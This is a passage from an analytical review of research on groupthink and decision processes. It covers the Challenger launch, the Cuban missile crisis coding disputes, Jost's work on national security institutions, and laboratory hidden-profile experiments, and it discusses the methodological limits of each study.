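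Neck and Moorhead's study of the jury in the car maker John DeLorean's 1984 drug trial supports the same conclusion as the Q-sort. They found five of the seven antecedents of groupthink, including cohesiveness, but none of its symptoms and no defects in the jury's decision-making. They attributed this mostly to the jury's methodical procedures.

### New evidence on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam

Coders who work from historians' accounts depend on what the historians knew. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had appeared since Janis wrote. He accepted that both decisions may have been seriously flawed, but concluded that Janis had overstated the role of the group's wish to stay close. In Kramer's view, Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and particularly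 wanted to avoid losses that would damage their reputations.

*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) introduced the journal issue in which Kramer's paper appeared. Turner and Pratkanis point out that the contributors relied on the same evidence but reached conclusions ranging from rejecting the theory outright to reviving it. They read Kramer as revising it, since a leader's wish to keep power might itself produce groupthink. This revision keeps the term, but a theory that allows any motive to produce groupthink predicts much less than one that names cohesiveness as the cause.

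The Bay of Pigs has other explanations. *Beyond Groupthink* ('t Hart, Stern and Sundelius, 1997) includes a chapter on "newgroup syndrome", the idea that members of a newly formed group are unsure of their roles and so defer too readily. Kennedy had been president for less than three months when the invasion began. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) proposes a "runaway norm" in both cases. One failure can fit all these theories, so studying it more closely may never settle which is right.

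The choice between these explanations doesn't matter much for forecasting, because Kennedy's group failed to question the CIA's assumptions whether its members were too close, too new or too worried about politics. But Kramer's account does make objectives harder to score. A coder who assumes that Kennedy's only aim was to overthrow Castro may record an incomplete survey of alternatives when Kennedy had considered some options and ruled them out because they would do too much political damage.

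### Two rescues that went wrong

The *Mayaguez* and Iran rescue missions are the clearest evidence in these case studies that vigilance does not guarantee success. After Cambodian forces seized the *Mayaguez*, President Ford ordered a military operation in which about forty American servicemen died. The Cambodians released the crew of about forty. President Carter's mission to Iran ended in the desert after several helicopters failed, and eight servicemen died when another helicopter hit a transport aircraft. Yet *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) quotes Tetlock and colleagues' finding that both decision-making groups showed "many more symptoms of vigilance than of groupthink".

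Analyses of the Iran hostage rescue mission conflict. Smith argued in *Groupthink and the hostage rescue mission* (1985) that groupthink helped to explain the failure, and claimed to find all eight symptoms. Esser prefers the Q-sort result because Smith's analysis was more casual. That seems right, but it is worrying that two analyses of the same well-known decision can differ so much.

Choi and Kim's explanation is that luck and execution also affect the outcome. They contrast the Iran mission with Israel's successful raid on Entebbe airport in 1976, and argue that execution can decide the result of such an operation almost regardless of how leaders chose it. A rescue may also be a reasonable gamble when every option is bad. Carter's group could have known the odds were poor and still preferred a rescue attempt to leaving the hostages where they were.

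Including the rescues also weakens the statistical case for Janis. None of the six groupthink decisions succeeded, while two of the four vigilant ones did. If process and outcome were unrelated, both successes would still fall among the vigilant decisions about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for Janis's original seven cases. Neither figure is much evidence about decisions in general, because researchers picked eight of the ten cases as failures. But the rescues are valuable because Janis had expected to find groupthink in them, and the Q-sort did not show it.

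### The Challenger launch

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is the closest historical parallel to a product release. NASA had a schedule to keep and a component with a known fault. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, wanted a delay, and managers had the power to grant one. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) recounts that the engineers warned in the hours before the launch that cold weather posed a risk to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints.

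The presidential commission on the Challenger accident reconstructed the teleconference held the night before the launch. Thiokol, the contractor that made the booster rockets, first advised against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and withdrew the objection, and the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

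Esser and Lindoerfer (1989), in *Groupthink and the space shuttle Challenger accident*, searched the commission's report for statements that showed the presence or absence of any antecedent, symptom or defect of groupthink. Of the 88 statements they scored, about twice as many pointed towards groupthink as against it. In the last 24 hours before the launch, the ratio rose and stayed high. Turner and colleagues note that the statements gave little evidence of a close-knit group, a biased leader or members with similar backgrounds, but did give evidence of pressure on dissenters, mindguards and biased processing of information.

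A ratio of two to one means little without a comparison, and nobody has applied the same coding to an equally detailed report on a successful launch. The commission's job was also to find out what had gone wrong. Esser and Lindoerfer conceded that the many defects might fit any theory of poor decision-making. Aldag and Fuller add that the rising ratio could reflect the way groups ordinarily converge as a decision approaches. Esser and Lindoerfer argued in defence that groupthink is a syndrome, which an analyst should recognise from the overall pattern even if some elements are missing.

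Even the pattern found depends on who reads the report. Moorhead, Ference and Neck used the same report in 1991 and found all eight symptoms but only five of the seven defects. Esser used it in 1995 and found five symptoms and all seven defects. They disagreed, among other things, about whether the group had failed to examine the risks of launching, which should be one of the easier points to establish from an official inquiry.

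Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) helps to explain this disagreement. NASA and Thiokol had examined the risk many times. O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights, and each time engineers looked for the cause and tried to fix it, for instance by adding heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk, as Hond puts it. Vaughan, a sociologist, called this process the normalisation of deviance.

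In Vaughan's account, the same sequence kept recurring. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review started from what the previous one had accepted, so the standard slipped gradually without anyone deciding to lower it. Geraghty, in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, adds that great faith in each joint's backup O-ring was part of NASA's culture.

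The commission's report had emphasised production pressure, rule violations and a cover-up, and the press portrayed the managers as having knowingly gambled with lives. Vaughan concluded that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct", and that the managers had largely followed NASA's own rules for accepting a risk. If she is right, a company cannot prevent such an accident just by making sure that everyone follows the procedure.

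The earlier safe flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. If every flight had a one in 25 chance of disaster, there would still be a 38 per cent chance that the first 24 all returned safely (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38).

Managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged O-rings, where no clear pattern appeared, although better evidence was available from the full set of flights. The commission examined all the flights and found damage on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, but on every launch below that temperature. By leaving out the undamaged flights, the managers had made the same mistake as a researcher who studies only fiascoes. In Janis and Mann's terms, this was a defect in how they searched for and used information, whether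 or not groupthink caused it.

Vaughan's account and the groupthink account can both be partly right. Years of accepting damage may explain why NASA managers found the warning unconvincing, while pressure in the teleconference may explain why Thiokol withdrew it. But the two explanations suggest different remedies. A devil's advocate might have helped Thiokol's engineers the night before the launch, but would have done less to correct a standard that had been slipping for years.

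They also suggest different ways of scoring a decision. A coder who looked only at the final teleconference would miss that the standard had slipped, and one who scored each earlier review separately might find little wrong with any of them. To detect the slippage, a coder would have to compare each launch decision with the standard NASA set before the first flight.

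## Coded samples of international crises

Political scientists have scored sets of international crises, including successes, in the same way, rather than studying only single disasters. These studies are the most direct tests of whether process defects are associated with bad outcomes, but the samples are small and the scorers usually knew how the crises had ended.

### Nineteen American crises

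Janis worked with the psychologist Gregory Herek and the political scientist Paul Huth on one of these studies, which covered 19 crises between 1947 and 1973 in which an American president and his advisers had to choose a policy. They used historical sources to record which of the seven defects each decision showed. Outside experts rated each outcome on two scales, its effect on America's vital interests and its effect on international conflict. Crises in which the decision showed many defects tended to end worse for American interests and were more likely to increase conflict.

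Esser points out that the process and the two outcomes were scored independently. A scorer who thought badly of a president's deliberations therefore could not also mark down the result. This is a clear advance on Janis's earlier case studies, in which the same person judged both process and outcome.

But the separation did not keep the people scoring the process blind to the outcome, since anyone who reads enough about a Cold War crisis to score the deliberations also learns how it ended. That knowledge alone could produce a moderate correlation between process and outcome scores. The outside experts' views of outcomes may in turn have been influenced by what they knew about the process. Someone who has often read that Kennedy's advisers deliberated carefully may judge what they achieved more favourably.

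Counting defects also treats them as equally serious. A president who has no contingency plan for a minor setback gets the same mark as one who has no plan for a war. Janis and Mann suggested scoring each criterion from zero to about ten, which would have allowed for such differences but also given coders more room to let the outcome of the crisis influence their scores.

Another difficulty is that the outcome scales test a somewhat different claim from the one in the theory. Janis and Mann claimed that vigilance helps decision-makers meet their own objectives, but the experts judged the effect on the country and on international conflict. A president who mainly wants to avoid looking weak before an election may get what he wanted from a crisis that did the country no good. A government may also accept more conflict for a time because it thinks its interests require it. The scales are still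 reasonable for anyone who cares about the consequences for the public.

Nor were the 19 crises fully independent of one another. Only five presidents held office in those years, and each tended to keep the same advisers and working habits from one crisis to the next. Suppose that process scores within a presidency correlate at 0.5, and outcomes do too. With an average of 3.8 crises per president, a standard correction for clustered data is

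1 + (3.8 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.7

Dividing 19 by 1.7 gives about 11, so the sample would provide about as much information as 11 unrelated crises. The figures of 0.5 are guesses, but a sample needs some such correction whenever a few leaders or organisations supply all the cases.

### The dispute over the missile crisis

The political scientist David Welch (1989) challenged Herek and colleagues' study in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* by re-examining the Cuban missile crisis, which he regarded as the best understood and most thoroughly documented of the 19 crises. He argued that they had used sources that looked incomplete in light of new evidence. He thought this cast doubt on both their conclusions and their criteria for a good process.

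Much new evidence had appeared. Kennedy had secretly recorded meetings of his advisory group, the ExComm, and transcripts were beginning to come out. Welch and Blight's *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* introduced some of them as a rare glimpse of how the government had made its decisions. In 1987 Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, also disclosed that the president had prepared a fallback that almost none of his advisers knew about. If necessary, the head of the United Nations would publicly propose that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States remove its own from Turkey.

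A coder working from books written before Rusk's disclosure could not have given Kennedy credit for this contingency plan. The disclosure makes Kennedy look better prepared, but it arguably makes the ExComm look worse, because the group was debating what to do without knowing about one of the options. Whether the score should rise or fall therefore depends on whether the coder is scoring the president or the group.

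Welch's doubt about the criteria is more serious for the theory than his doubt about the sources. The missile crisis is Janis's leading example of a vigilant decision that succeeded. If fuller records showed that Kennedy's group had skipped several of the seven tasks and still done well, a defender of the study could accept the case as evidence against the link between process and outcome. The defender could also say that the group did what mattered and that the list of defects is a poor description of good decision-making. Either response would be reasonable for a single case, but a researcher who revises the criteria whenever a successful decision does not meet them will always find that good processes succeed.

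*Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1989) replied to Welch in the same issue of the journal. As the title suggests, the argument was about one crisis, which raises the question of how much a single case could change the overall result, even if Welch were entirely right about it.

One mistaken score would not have created the finding unless it was badly wrong. Suppose, for example, that defects and bad outcomes correlated at 0.60 across the 19 crises, and that the missile crisis was 1.5 standard deviations better than average on both measures. Leaving it out would lower the correlation to 0.54. Giving it an average process score instead would lower the correlation to 0.51. Moving its process score to the other extreme, 1.5 standard deviations worse than average, would lower the correlation to 0.37, which is too low to be statistically significant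 with 19 cases.

That does not answer Welch's objection, because the other 18 crises had less complete records. If historians were missing important facts about the best-documented case, they were presumably missing more about the others. Random gaps would only weaken the correlation, but gaps that depend on the outcome could inflate it. Advisers have more reason to reveal the warnings that others ignored after a failure than after a success. The missile crisis was a success, and one of the best-known accounts of President Kennedy's deliberations is a memoir by his brother Robert.

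The exchange therefore casts more doubt on the individual scores than on the direction of the result. With the tapes and transcripts now available, coders could score the missile crisis using only records made before the outcome, though they would still recognise the case.

### Causes of the defects, and a new set of cases

Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow, political scientists, extended this work over the next two decades. In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), they returned to the same 19 crises to study what had caused the errors in processing information. Five conditions were associated with more errors. Two were organisational: no tradition of impartial leadership or of methodical procedures. The others were overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure towards uniformity. Similar backgrounds among members and a recent failure were not associated with more errors.

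The last three of the five conditions are symptoms of groupthink, and they overlap with the errors they are supposed to explain. For example, a closed-minded group is already processing information in a biased way. The result for methodical procedures is more informative, because a government can have rules for surveying options and still ignore them in a crisis. It also agrees with the Q-sort of Janis's cases, in which faulty procedures mattered but cohesiveness did not. The negative result on similar backgrounds conflicts with McCauley's reading of Janis's cases, but both samples were too small to show which is right.

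*Explaining groupthink* (1999) examined whether the president's personality was related to how decisions were structured and made in the 19 crises. It measured three traits: conceptual complexity (roughly, how readily someone sees several sides of a question), belief in one's ability to control events, and need for affiliation. Only conceptual complexity had a strong link. The scores came from what presidents said at press conferences, which makes them less vulnerable to hindsight than a historian's judgement of character. But the sample includes only five presidents, so other differences between, for example, Truman's White House and Kennedy's could explain the same pattern.

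None of this adds new evidence on whether defects lead to bad outcomes. The three studies cover the same 19 crises, so anything unusual about those crises or the books written on them could bias all three.

Schafer and Crichlow's 2002 study is therefore the more important test. It covered 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993, none of which were in the earlier sample. They wrote rules for what a coder must see to record each feature of the decision process as present, and coded each case after extensive reading. Twenty-one foreign policy experts answered a survey about the outcomes. Schafer and Crichlow then used regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the outcome when the others are held constant.

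The quality of information processing and the structure of the group were each significantly related to both outcomes (national interests and the level of international conflict). Features of the situation mattered very little to the outcomes and little to the quality of processing.

Averaging the ratings of 21 experts rather than two makes the outcome measure more reliable. Suppose a single expert's rating of an outcome has a reliability of 0.3, because experts disagree a great deal about what served the national interest. The average of two experts' ratings would have a reliability of 0.46, and the average of 21 would have 0.90. If the process scores have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.28 with two experts and about 0.40 with 21. But averaging does not remove the effect of opinions the experts share, such as a belief that a certain president's foreign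 policy was chaotic.

If hard crises caused both hasty deliberation and bad results, features of the situation should have predicted both, but they hardly did. This is useful evidence against difficulty as the explanation for the link between process and outcome, but it is limited. With 31 cases, a factor whose true correlation with outcomes is 0.3 would reach significance only about 37 per cent of the time, even before other factors are added to the regression. The measures may also have missed the kind of difficulty that matters most, since a crisis can allow plenty of time and still offer no good option.

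Group structure was also related to outcomes. In Janis's chain, though, an impartial leader or a methodical procedure helps only by improving the process, so group structure should add nothing to a regression that includes a perfect measure of the process. A remaining link could mean that structure also helps in some other way, such as by making a policy easier to carry out. A simpler explanation is that the process scores are imperfect and group structure picks up some of what they miss.

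In *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (2010), Schafer and Crichlow analysed 39 cases across nine administrations and combined the leader's personality, the group's structure and the exchanges between its members in one explanation. They concluded that some ways of making decisions limit policymakers' ability to achieve their goals and advance the national interest. In a review of the book, *Group Thinking* (2010), Fulton praised the exhaustive statistical analysis but considered the title misleading, and the book does cover much more than groupthink. By then, research on the link from process to outcome no longer depended on Janis's idea that closeness within the group was the main cause of poor decisions.

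The same link appeared in a later set of decisions, with different experts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is weaker evidence against hindsight bias, because the coders again worked from case studies by people who knew what had happened. Operational definitions should reduce that bias a little, because coders use them to judge specific behaviour. On this evidence, there is probably a real association between process quality and crisis outcomes, but its strength is very uncertain.

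*Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) avoids a further problem, the selection of cases, by covering every American case in the International Crisis Behavior data set, a standard list of crises. Leaders' traits, the structure of their advisory groups and the political context were all related to how severe American violence was and how central it was to the response. This held after controlling for the setting of the conflict and the difference in power between the two sides. But the amount of force a president uses is largely part of the decision rather than its outcome, and a careful group might choose more force than a careless one. The study is therefore better evidence that advisory arrangements affect choices than that they affect whether the choices work.

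### The other side of the crisis

Herek, Schafer and their colleagues used one government's decision-making to explain how crises ended. But the Cuban missile crisis ended as it did partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw his missiles, which even the best American decision process could not have guaranteed.

How much it matters to leave out the other side's decision process depends on the outcome being studied. For national interests, a crisis is something like a contest. Suppose that the difference between the two sides' process quality correlates with the result at 0.50, and that quality varies equally and independently on each side. A researcher who measures only one side will then find a correlation of 0.50 / √2, or about 0.35. In this example, a study of American decisions alone would understate the influence of decision-making.

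International conflict is different because both sides can avoid a war they don't want, so good decisions by one government may add to good decisions by the other instead of cancelling them. One reckless government may also escalate a crisis, however carefully its opponent behaves. Scoring both sides requires records from both, and closed governments seldom release minutes of their deliberations. One alternative is to score something outsiders can observe in almost any country.

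### National security institutions in 152 countries

In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, asks why some states start international crises that fail to achieve their aims, and measures the institutions through which leaders receive advice. States have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the crises they have initiated since the end of the Second World War.

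Jost argues that leaders often miscalculate because information already held somewhere in their government doesn't reach them, or reaches them unchecked. Two features of a government's institutions affect this. One is how easily the leader can get information from diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers. The other is how easily those officials can see and challenge one another's information. The three main designs differ as follows.

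| Design | How information travels | What tends to go wrong | Example from the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Officials take part in deliberations with the leader and can check one another's claims | Least likely to mislead the leader, though no protection against bad luck | United States under Eisenhower, Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 |
| Siloed | Each ministry reports up to the leader, with little exchange between ministries | The leader hears plenty, but some of it is biased and nobody corrects it | Pakistan before the Kargil war of 1999 |
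| Fragmented | The leader decides largely without the ministries | Available information never arrives, and officials stop looking for more | India under Nehru before the 1962 war with China |

Mastro (2025) reviews the book in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* and notes that Jost has a fourth category, dictatorial institutions, which is too rare to get much attention.

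Jost's data cover 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely than those with siloed or fragmented ones to start crises in which they failed to achieve their core objectives. Mastro considers the book's biggest statistical contribution to be the finding that institutional design predicted crisis decision-making better than regime type did. In a later article for *International Studies Quarterly*, Jost again found that crisis performance depended on institutional design. The article supports the book's result but is not an independent replication, because it uses the same kind of data over the same period.

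A large data set can make even a modest difference statistically significant, so a forecaster cannot infer the size of a difference from its significance. If an analysis counts the crises that a country starts and then fails in, the result also depends on how many crises the country starts. Suppose two countries both fail in 60 per cent of the crises they start, but one starts five and the other ten. The first has three failures and the second has six, although neither is better at winning.

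*Decision by Design* (Jost, 2018), the doctoral dissertation that preceded the book, provides some evidence for this possibility. It found that countries with stronger national security institutions had fewer crises in the first place. Counting failures is still sensible, because a well-informed leader ought to avoid confrontations that are likely to fail. But some leaders may also avoid confrontations they would have won, and a count of failures leaves out those missed opportunities.

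### What formal institutions can and cannot measure

Much of Jost's coding concerns facts settled before a crisis begins, which is the main advantage of the approach. A coder who knows how a war ended has much less room for bias when recording whether a foreign minister had a seat on the national security council than when judging whether the minister's arguments received a fair hearing. For the dissertation, Jost recorded 857 decision-making and coordinating bodies, along with 5,339 chief executives, defence ministers, foreign ministers and senior intelligence advisers.

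Formal arrangements can be misleading, though. The United States has had a National Security Council since 1947, and Eisenhower used it heavily. President Johnson kept the council but made many of his decisions on Vietnam at informal Tuesday lunches. A coder who looked only at the law would give both presidents similar scores. Jost defines institutions as both formal and informal rules, and treats Johnson's as unusually fragmented for a stable democracy. That is surely the better description of how Johnson worked. But evidence about informal practice often comes from historians and participants, and hindsight can bias their accounts in a way that the formal measure avoids.

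An institution is also a condition for good decision-making, not the decision-making itself. A leader may meet with every relevant official and ignore them all, while a leader without a council may still telephone the right people. Jost's statistics relate institutions to outcomes without scoring the decisions in between. If institutions affected outcomes only through those decisions, the effect should be fairly small, so a large one would suggest that they also affect outcomes in other ways.

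Other factors could plausibly explain the link between institutions and crisis outcomes. Jost cites Caitlin Talmadge's finding that dictatorships fight badly when they organise their armies to prevent coups. A ruler who fears his generals may both exclude them from decisions and weaken the army, then lose a crisis mainly because the army is weak. Jost answers that the same arrangements make it harder for the ruler to realise how weak the army has become. Alliances could also affect both institutions and outcomes. According to Mastro, Jost found that US allies were more likely to have integrated institutions. An ally with American backing may well get its way more often, however it makes decisions. A fair estimate of the effect of institutions has to compare states with similar armies and allies.

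For this reason, the book's case studies compare crises under different institutions within the same regime. In 1962, when Mao Zedong still allowed inclusive deliberation, China avoided serious miscalculation in a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan. By 1969, Mao distrusted the party's officials and had cut himself off from them. He had Chinese troops ambush Soviet forces on the border, believing this would lead Moscow to ease tensions. Chinese diplomats had privately doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe, but their doubts didn't reach him effectively. The comparison holds the leader and the political system constant, unlike a comparison between China and Sweden, but other conditions differed. In 1969, Mao faced a different opponent, and China had been through the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution.

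The cases also allow a rare comparison of both sides of a conflict. Jost classifies India's institutions as fragmented and China's as integrated when the two countries went to war in 1962. Nehru had placed military outposts in disputed territory because he thought China was unlikely to retaliate, although his defence advisers feared that India could not hold them. India lost the war. This one case proves little, but a researcher could use the same data to examine whether states do better when their institutions are more integrated than their opponent's.

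Mastro finds the argument convincing overall but doubts that the information in such cases was as clear as it looks afterwards. Johnson's government had run war games that predicted escalation would not force North Vietnam to give up its support for the insurgency in the South. This was one of several assessments at the time, though to a historian it looks like a warning that Johnson should have heeded. Somebody in a large bureaucracy will usually have predicted the actual result, so a correct warning in the files is not enough to show that leaders should have heeded it. We also need to know how often similar warnings were wrong.

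Mastro adds that officials may be as ignorant as the leader, in which case no committee structure can get the information to the leader. Leaders who receive accurate information may also misread it, because people tend to fit new facts into what they already believe. Mastro cites Keren Yarhi-Milo's research, which found that leaders judging an adversary's intentions give great weight to personal impressions, such as those from a face-to-face meeting, while intelligence organisations focus on what they specialise in, typically military capabilities. Having them deliberate together might correct both errors, or it might only produce an argument that the leader settles by instinct.

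*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), by Jost and three colleagues, covers 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The researchers used machine learning to estimate how hawkish (inclined to favour force) 1,134 decision-makers were. Hawkish advisers gave more hawkish advice, and their views affected what presidents decided. An integrated council full of hawks may therefore examine the evidence less well than its membership list suggests. The study does not measure how the policies turned out, but its size shows that researchers can study deliberations well beyond a few dozen famous cases.

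The theory also does not account for time pressure. Mastro asks which kinds of bureaucracy can bring information together fastest, and how much information is enough. An integrated system that needs a week to reconcile the views of three ministries may be excellent for planning a confrontation but too slow for responding to one. Jost's evidence comes from crises that states chose to start, where leaders often have some control over the timing, so it may apply less to a government surprised by foreign troops crossing its border.

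### Why leaders accept worse advice

Jost argues that some leaders do without integrated institutions, even if these help states to avoid failure, because well-informed officials are dangerous to the people they advise. A foreign minister who knows why a policy is foolish can tell the legislature or the press. A general with a seat at the centre of government is better placed to organise a coup. Leaders therefore tend to choose integrated institutions only when they don't think a capable bureaucracy threatens them.

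Leaders who do feel threatened choose between the other two designs according to their agenda. A leader whose survival depends on domestic policy loses little by ignoring diplomats and generals, and tends towards fragmented institutions. A leader who faces serious threats from abroad needs their advice, and siloed institutions offer a compromise: he hears from each ministry, but the ministries find it harder to combine against him. Jost's American example of the first kind of leader is Johnson, who had an ambitious domestic programme and feared that officials would undermine it.

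A process that is bad for the country can therefore be rational for the leader who designed it. Telling him that integrated councils produce better decisions will not change much, because he may already know that and be giving up some accuracy for his own safety. Janis, by contrast, describes advisers who sincerely want the right answer and don't notice that they are suppressing doubts. A leader who is protecting himself would see some of Janis's remedies, such as inviting outside experts to challenge the group, as a threat.

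Leaders' reasons for choosing a design also make the statistics harder to interpret. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another. Most of these did so years after taking office, and more than a third did so more than once. Researchers can therefore compare the same leader under different institutions, which holds fixed traits such as personality constant. But if leaders change their institutions when they begin to fear a coup or lose control of domestic politics, the same troubles may also push them into reckless confrontations. Worse information would then explain only part of any rise in failed crises after the change, and the political trouble would explain some of the rest.

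## Laboratory experiments on group decisions

In a laboratory, researchers can assign leaders, threats and procedures to groups at random, so that groups working in different ways face equally hard problems. Historians cannot choose which presidents have domineering advisers or face the hardest crises. Many laboratory experiments also use a task with a known right answer, which removes most of the luck and most of the disagreement about whether a decision turned out well.

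Random assignment can show that a leader's style or a procedure changes decisions, but not that it does so through the seven defects, because experimenters don't assign the defects themselves.

### Leaders, friends and threats

In 1977, Flowers trained the leaders of four-person groups either to be directive or to encourage participation. Some groups were made up of friends and others of strangers, and each group had to deal with several crises at a school, including money troubles and a possible strike. According to Turner and colleagues, groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts from the case, while friendship made no difference.

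Leana's 1985 experiment had a similar design. Groups had 20 minutes to decide which of a company's employees to lay off, and some of the groups had already worked together in class for 15 weeks. Directive leaders again reduced the number of solutions that groups proposed and discussed. Groups that heard the leader's solution early tended to adopt it, but their members privately agreed with the group's decision less than members of other groups did. That looks more like compliance with the leader than the sincere agreement Janis described. Contrary to his theory, groups whose members knew each other shared more information and censored themselves less than groups of strangers.

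Two other experiments that Esser reviewed, by Fodor and Smith in 1982 and Richardson in 1994, also found that groups mentioned fewer facts under leaders who were directive or had a strong need for power. A fifth study, by Moorhead and Montanari, found that groups whose leaders promoted a favourite option discouraged dissent more but also considered more alternatives. However, those leaders had emerged on their own, so the comparison was not randomised.

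Leadership therefore affected process fairly consistently, as it did in the historical cases, although this is partly true by definition, as Aldag and Fuller objected. These experiments provide little evidence about outcomes. Flowers did not measure the quality of decisions. Richardson did, but Esser's summary of that experiment lists no effect of leadership on decision quality.

The evidence on cohesiveness is much weaker. In 1994, Mullen and three colleagues combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relation between a group's cohesiveness and the quality of its decisions. Their data suggested that cohesiveness might worsen decisions in larger groups held together by personal liking rather than commitment to the task. Experimenters have often created cohesiveness by telling strangers that their personalities match or by offering a prize to the best group. These methods are unlikely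 to produce the loyalty of a president's inner circle.

Turner and colleagues tried to create conditions closer to those Janis described. They asked 60 groups of three students to improve an assembly line on which an ageing worker, Joe, was slowing down the others. Coders scored the solutions from 1 to 7. Removing Joe from his station earned a 3, while rotating the workers every hour so that work never piled up earned a 7.

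To make some groups cohesive, the researchers gave them a name and name tags, and had them spend five minutes listing what they had in common. The other groups listed their differences. To create a threat, they filmed some groups and warned them that recordings of groups that worked badly would be used to train students and company staff. The average scores were:

| | Low cohesion | High cohesion |
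|---|---|---|
| Low threat | 2.32 | 3.40 |
| High threat | 3.87 | 2.39 |

Cohesion and threat each seemed to help on their own, but groups with both did badly. So did groups with neither.

In a later experiment, all 41 groups were cohesive. Threat reduced the average score from 3.66 to 2.17, but threatened groups scored 3.68 when they worked with background music that the researchers had described as distracting. The music had made no difference in a pretest. Turner and colleagues concluded that groupthink is partly an effort to protect the group's image, and that an excuse for failure, such as the music, makes this effort unnecessary.

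These are the best laboratory results in favour of Janis, but they do not show that the conditions affected decisions by causing the seven defects. Members' reports of those defects hardly differed between conditions. Groups in every condition recalled about the same number of objectives, alternatives and case facts, and threatened groups said they were more willing to keep looking after finding an acceptable solution. Threat may have harmed decisions in a way the list of defects does not cover, or members may not have noticed or admitted what their group had failed to do.

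Questionnaires about groupthink can also be unreliable. Richardson used a commercial one, the Groupthink Index, whose scales for individual symptoms had reliabilities between 0.02 and 0.46. Even at 0.46, random error would shrink a true correlation by about a third (√0.46 ≈ 0.68). Recordings and transcripts of a group's discussions are a better basis for scoring its process than its members' opinions.

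### Facts that only one member knows

In 1985, two psychologists introduced a task that makes it easy to observe one defect, the failure to bring out relevant information. Researchers call the task a hidden profile because the best option looks inferior to every member until the group combines what its members know.

Three directors of the invented chemical company must choose between a riverside and an inland site. Each fact below favours one site, and all the facts count equally.

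| Director | Facts for the riverside site | Facts for the inland site | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Cheap land, rail link, skilled workers | Room to expand, government grant | Riverside, 3 to 2 |
| Engineering | Cheap land, rail link, skilled workers | Room to expand, no flood risk | Riverside, 3 to 2 |
| Operations | Cheap land, rail link, skilled workers | Room to expand, cheaper power | Riverside, 3 to 2 |
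| All three together | Cheap land, rail link, skilled workers | Room to expand, government grant, no flood risk, cheaper power | Inland, 4 to 3 |

An immediate vote would be unanimous for the wrong site. Discussion could correct this, but probably won't. If each director has an even chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three will come up 87.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5³), and a fact known to only one will come up half the time. On average, the board will hear 2.6 points for the riverside site (3 × 0.875) and 2.4 for the inland site (0.875 + 3 × 0.5). This happens even if nobody is biased. If directors also prefer to mention facts that support their favourite, the inland site does even worse.

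In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had 228 students meet in groups of four to choose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, and the others had four good points each. In some groups, every member read all the information about the candidates. In the rest, each member read all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of his good ones, although the group as a whole had all eight good points.

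Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 per cent chose the best candidate, compared with 18 per cent of the 38 groups with scattered information. The students knew that others might have read different facts, but in the groups with scattered information, individual support for the best candidate was slightly lower after discussion than before. The facts that members remembered better afterwards were mainly the winner's good points, most of which they had already known.

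Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at the start, so in some groups they split the initial support between the two inferior candidates. This made no significant difference. All seven groups that found the best candidate when information was scattered among members had, by chance, at least two members who favoured him from the beginning. Disagreement may be of little use if nobody in the group supports the best option.

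The result held up in a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (2024), their main finding was that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was scattered than when everyone had all of it. The size of this effect depends on whether "eight times" refers to the odds of success, as is common in meta-analyses of yes-or-no results, or to the success rate. If 80 per cent of fully informed groups succeed, dividing the odds by eight gives a success rate of 33 per cent, while dividing the rate by eight gives 10 per cent.

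*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which groups picked an inferior option most of the time, even though their members had financial incentives to get the answer right and the same preferences about what they were choosing.

### Sharing facts and weighing them

Failure to share facts may not be the whole problem, but some evidence suggests that a procedure that brought out more of them would improve decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Groups talked more about what everyone already knew, but the quality of their decisions was affected only by how much they discussed information that not everyone had beforehand.

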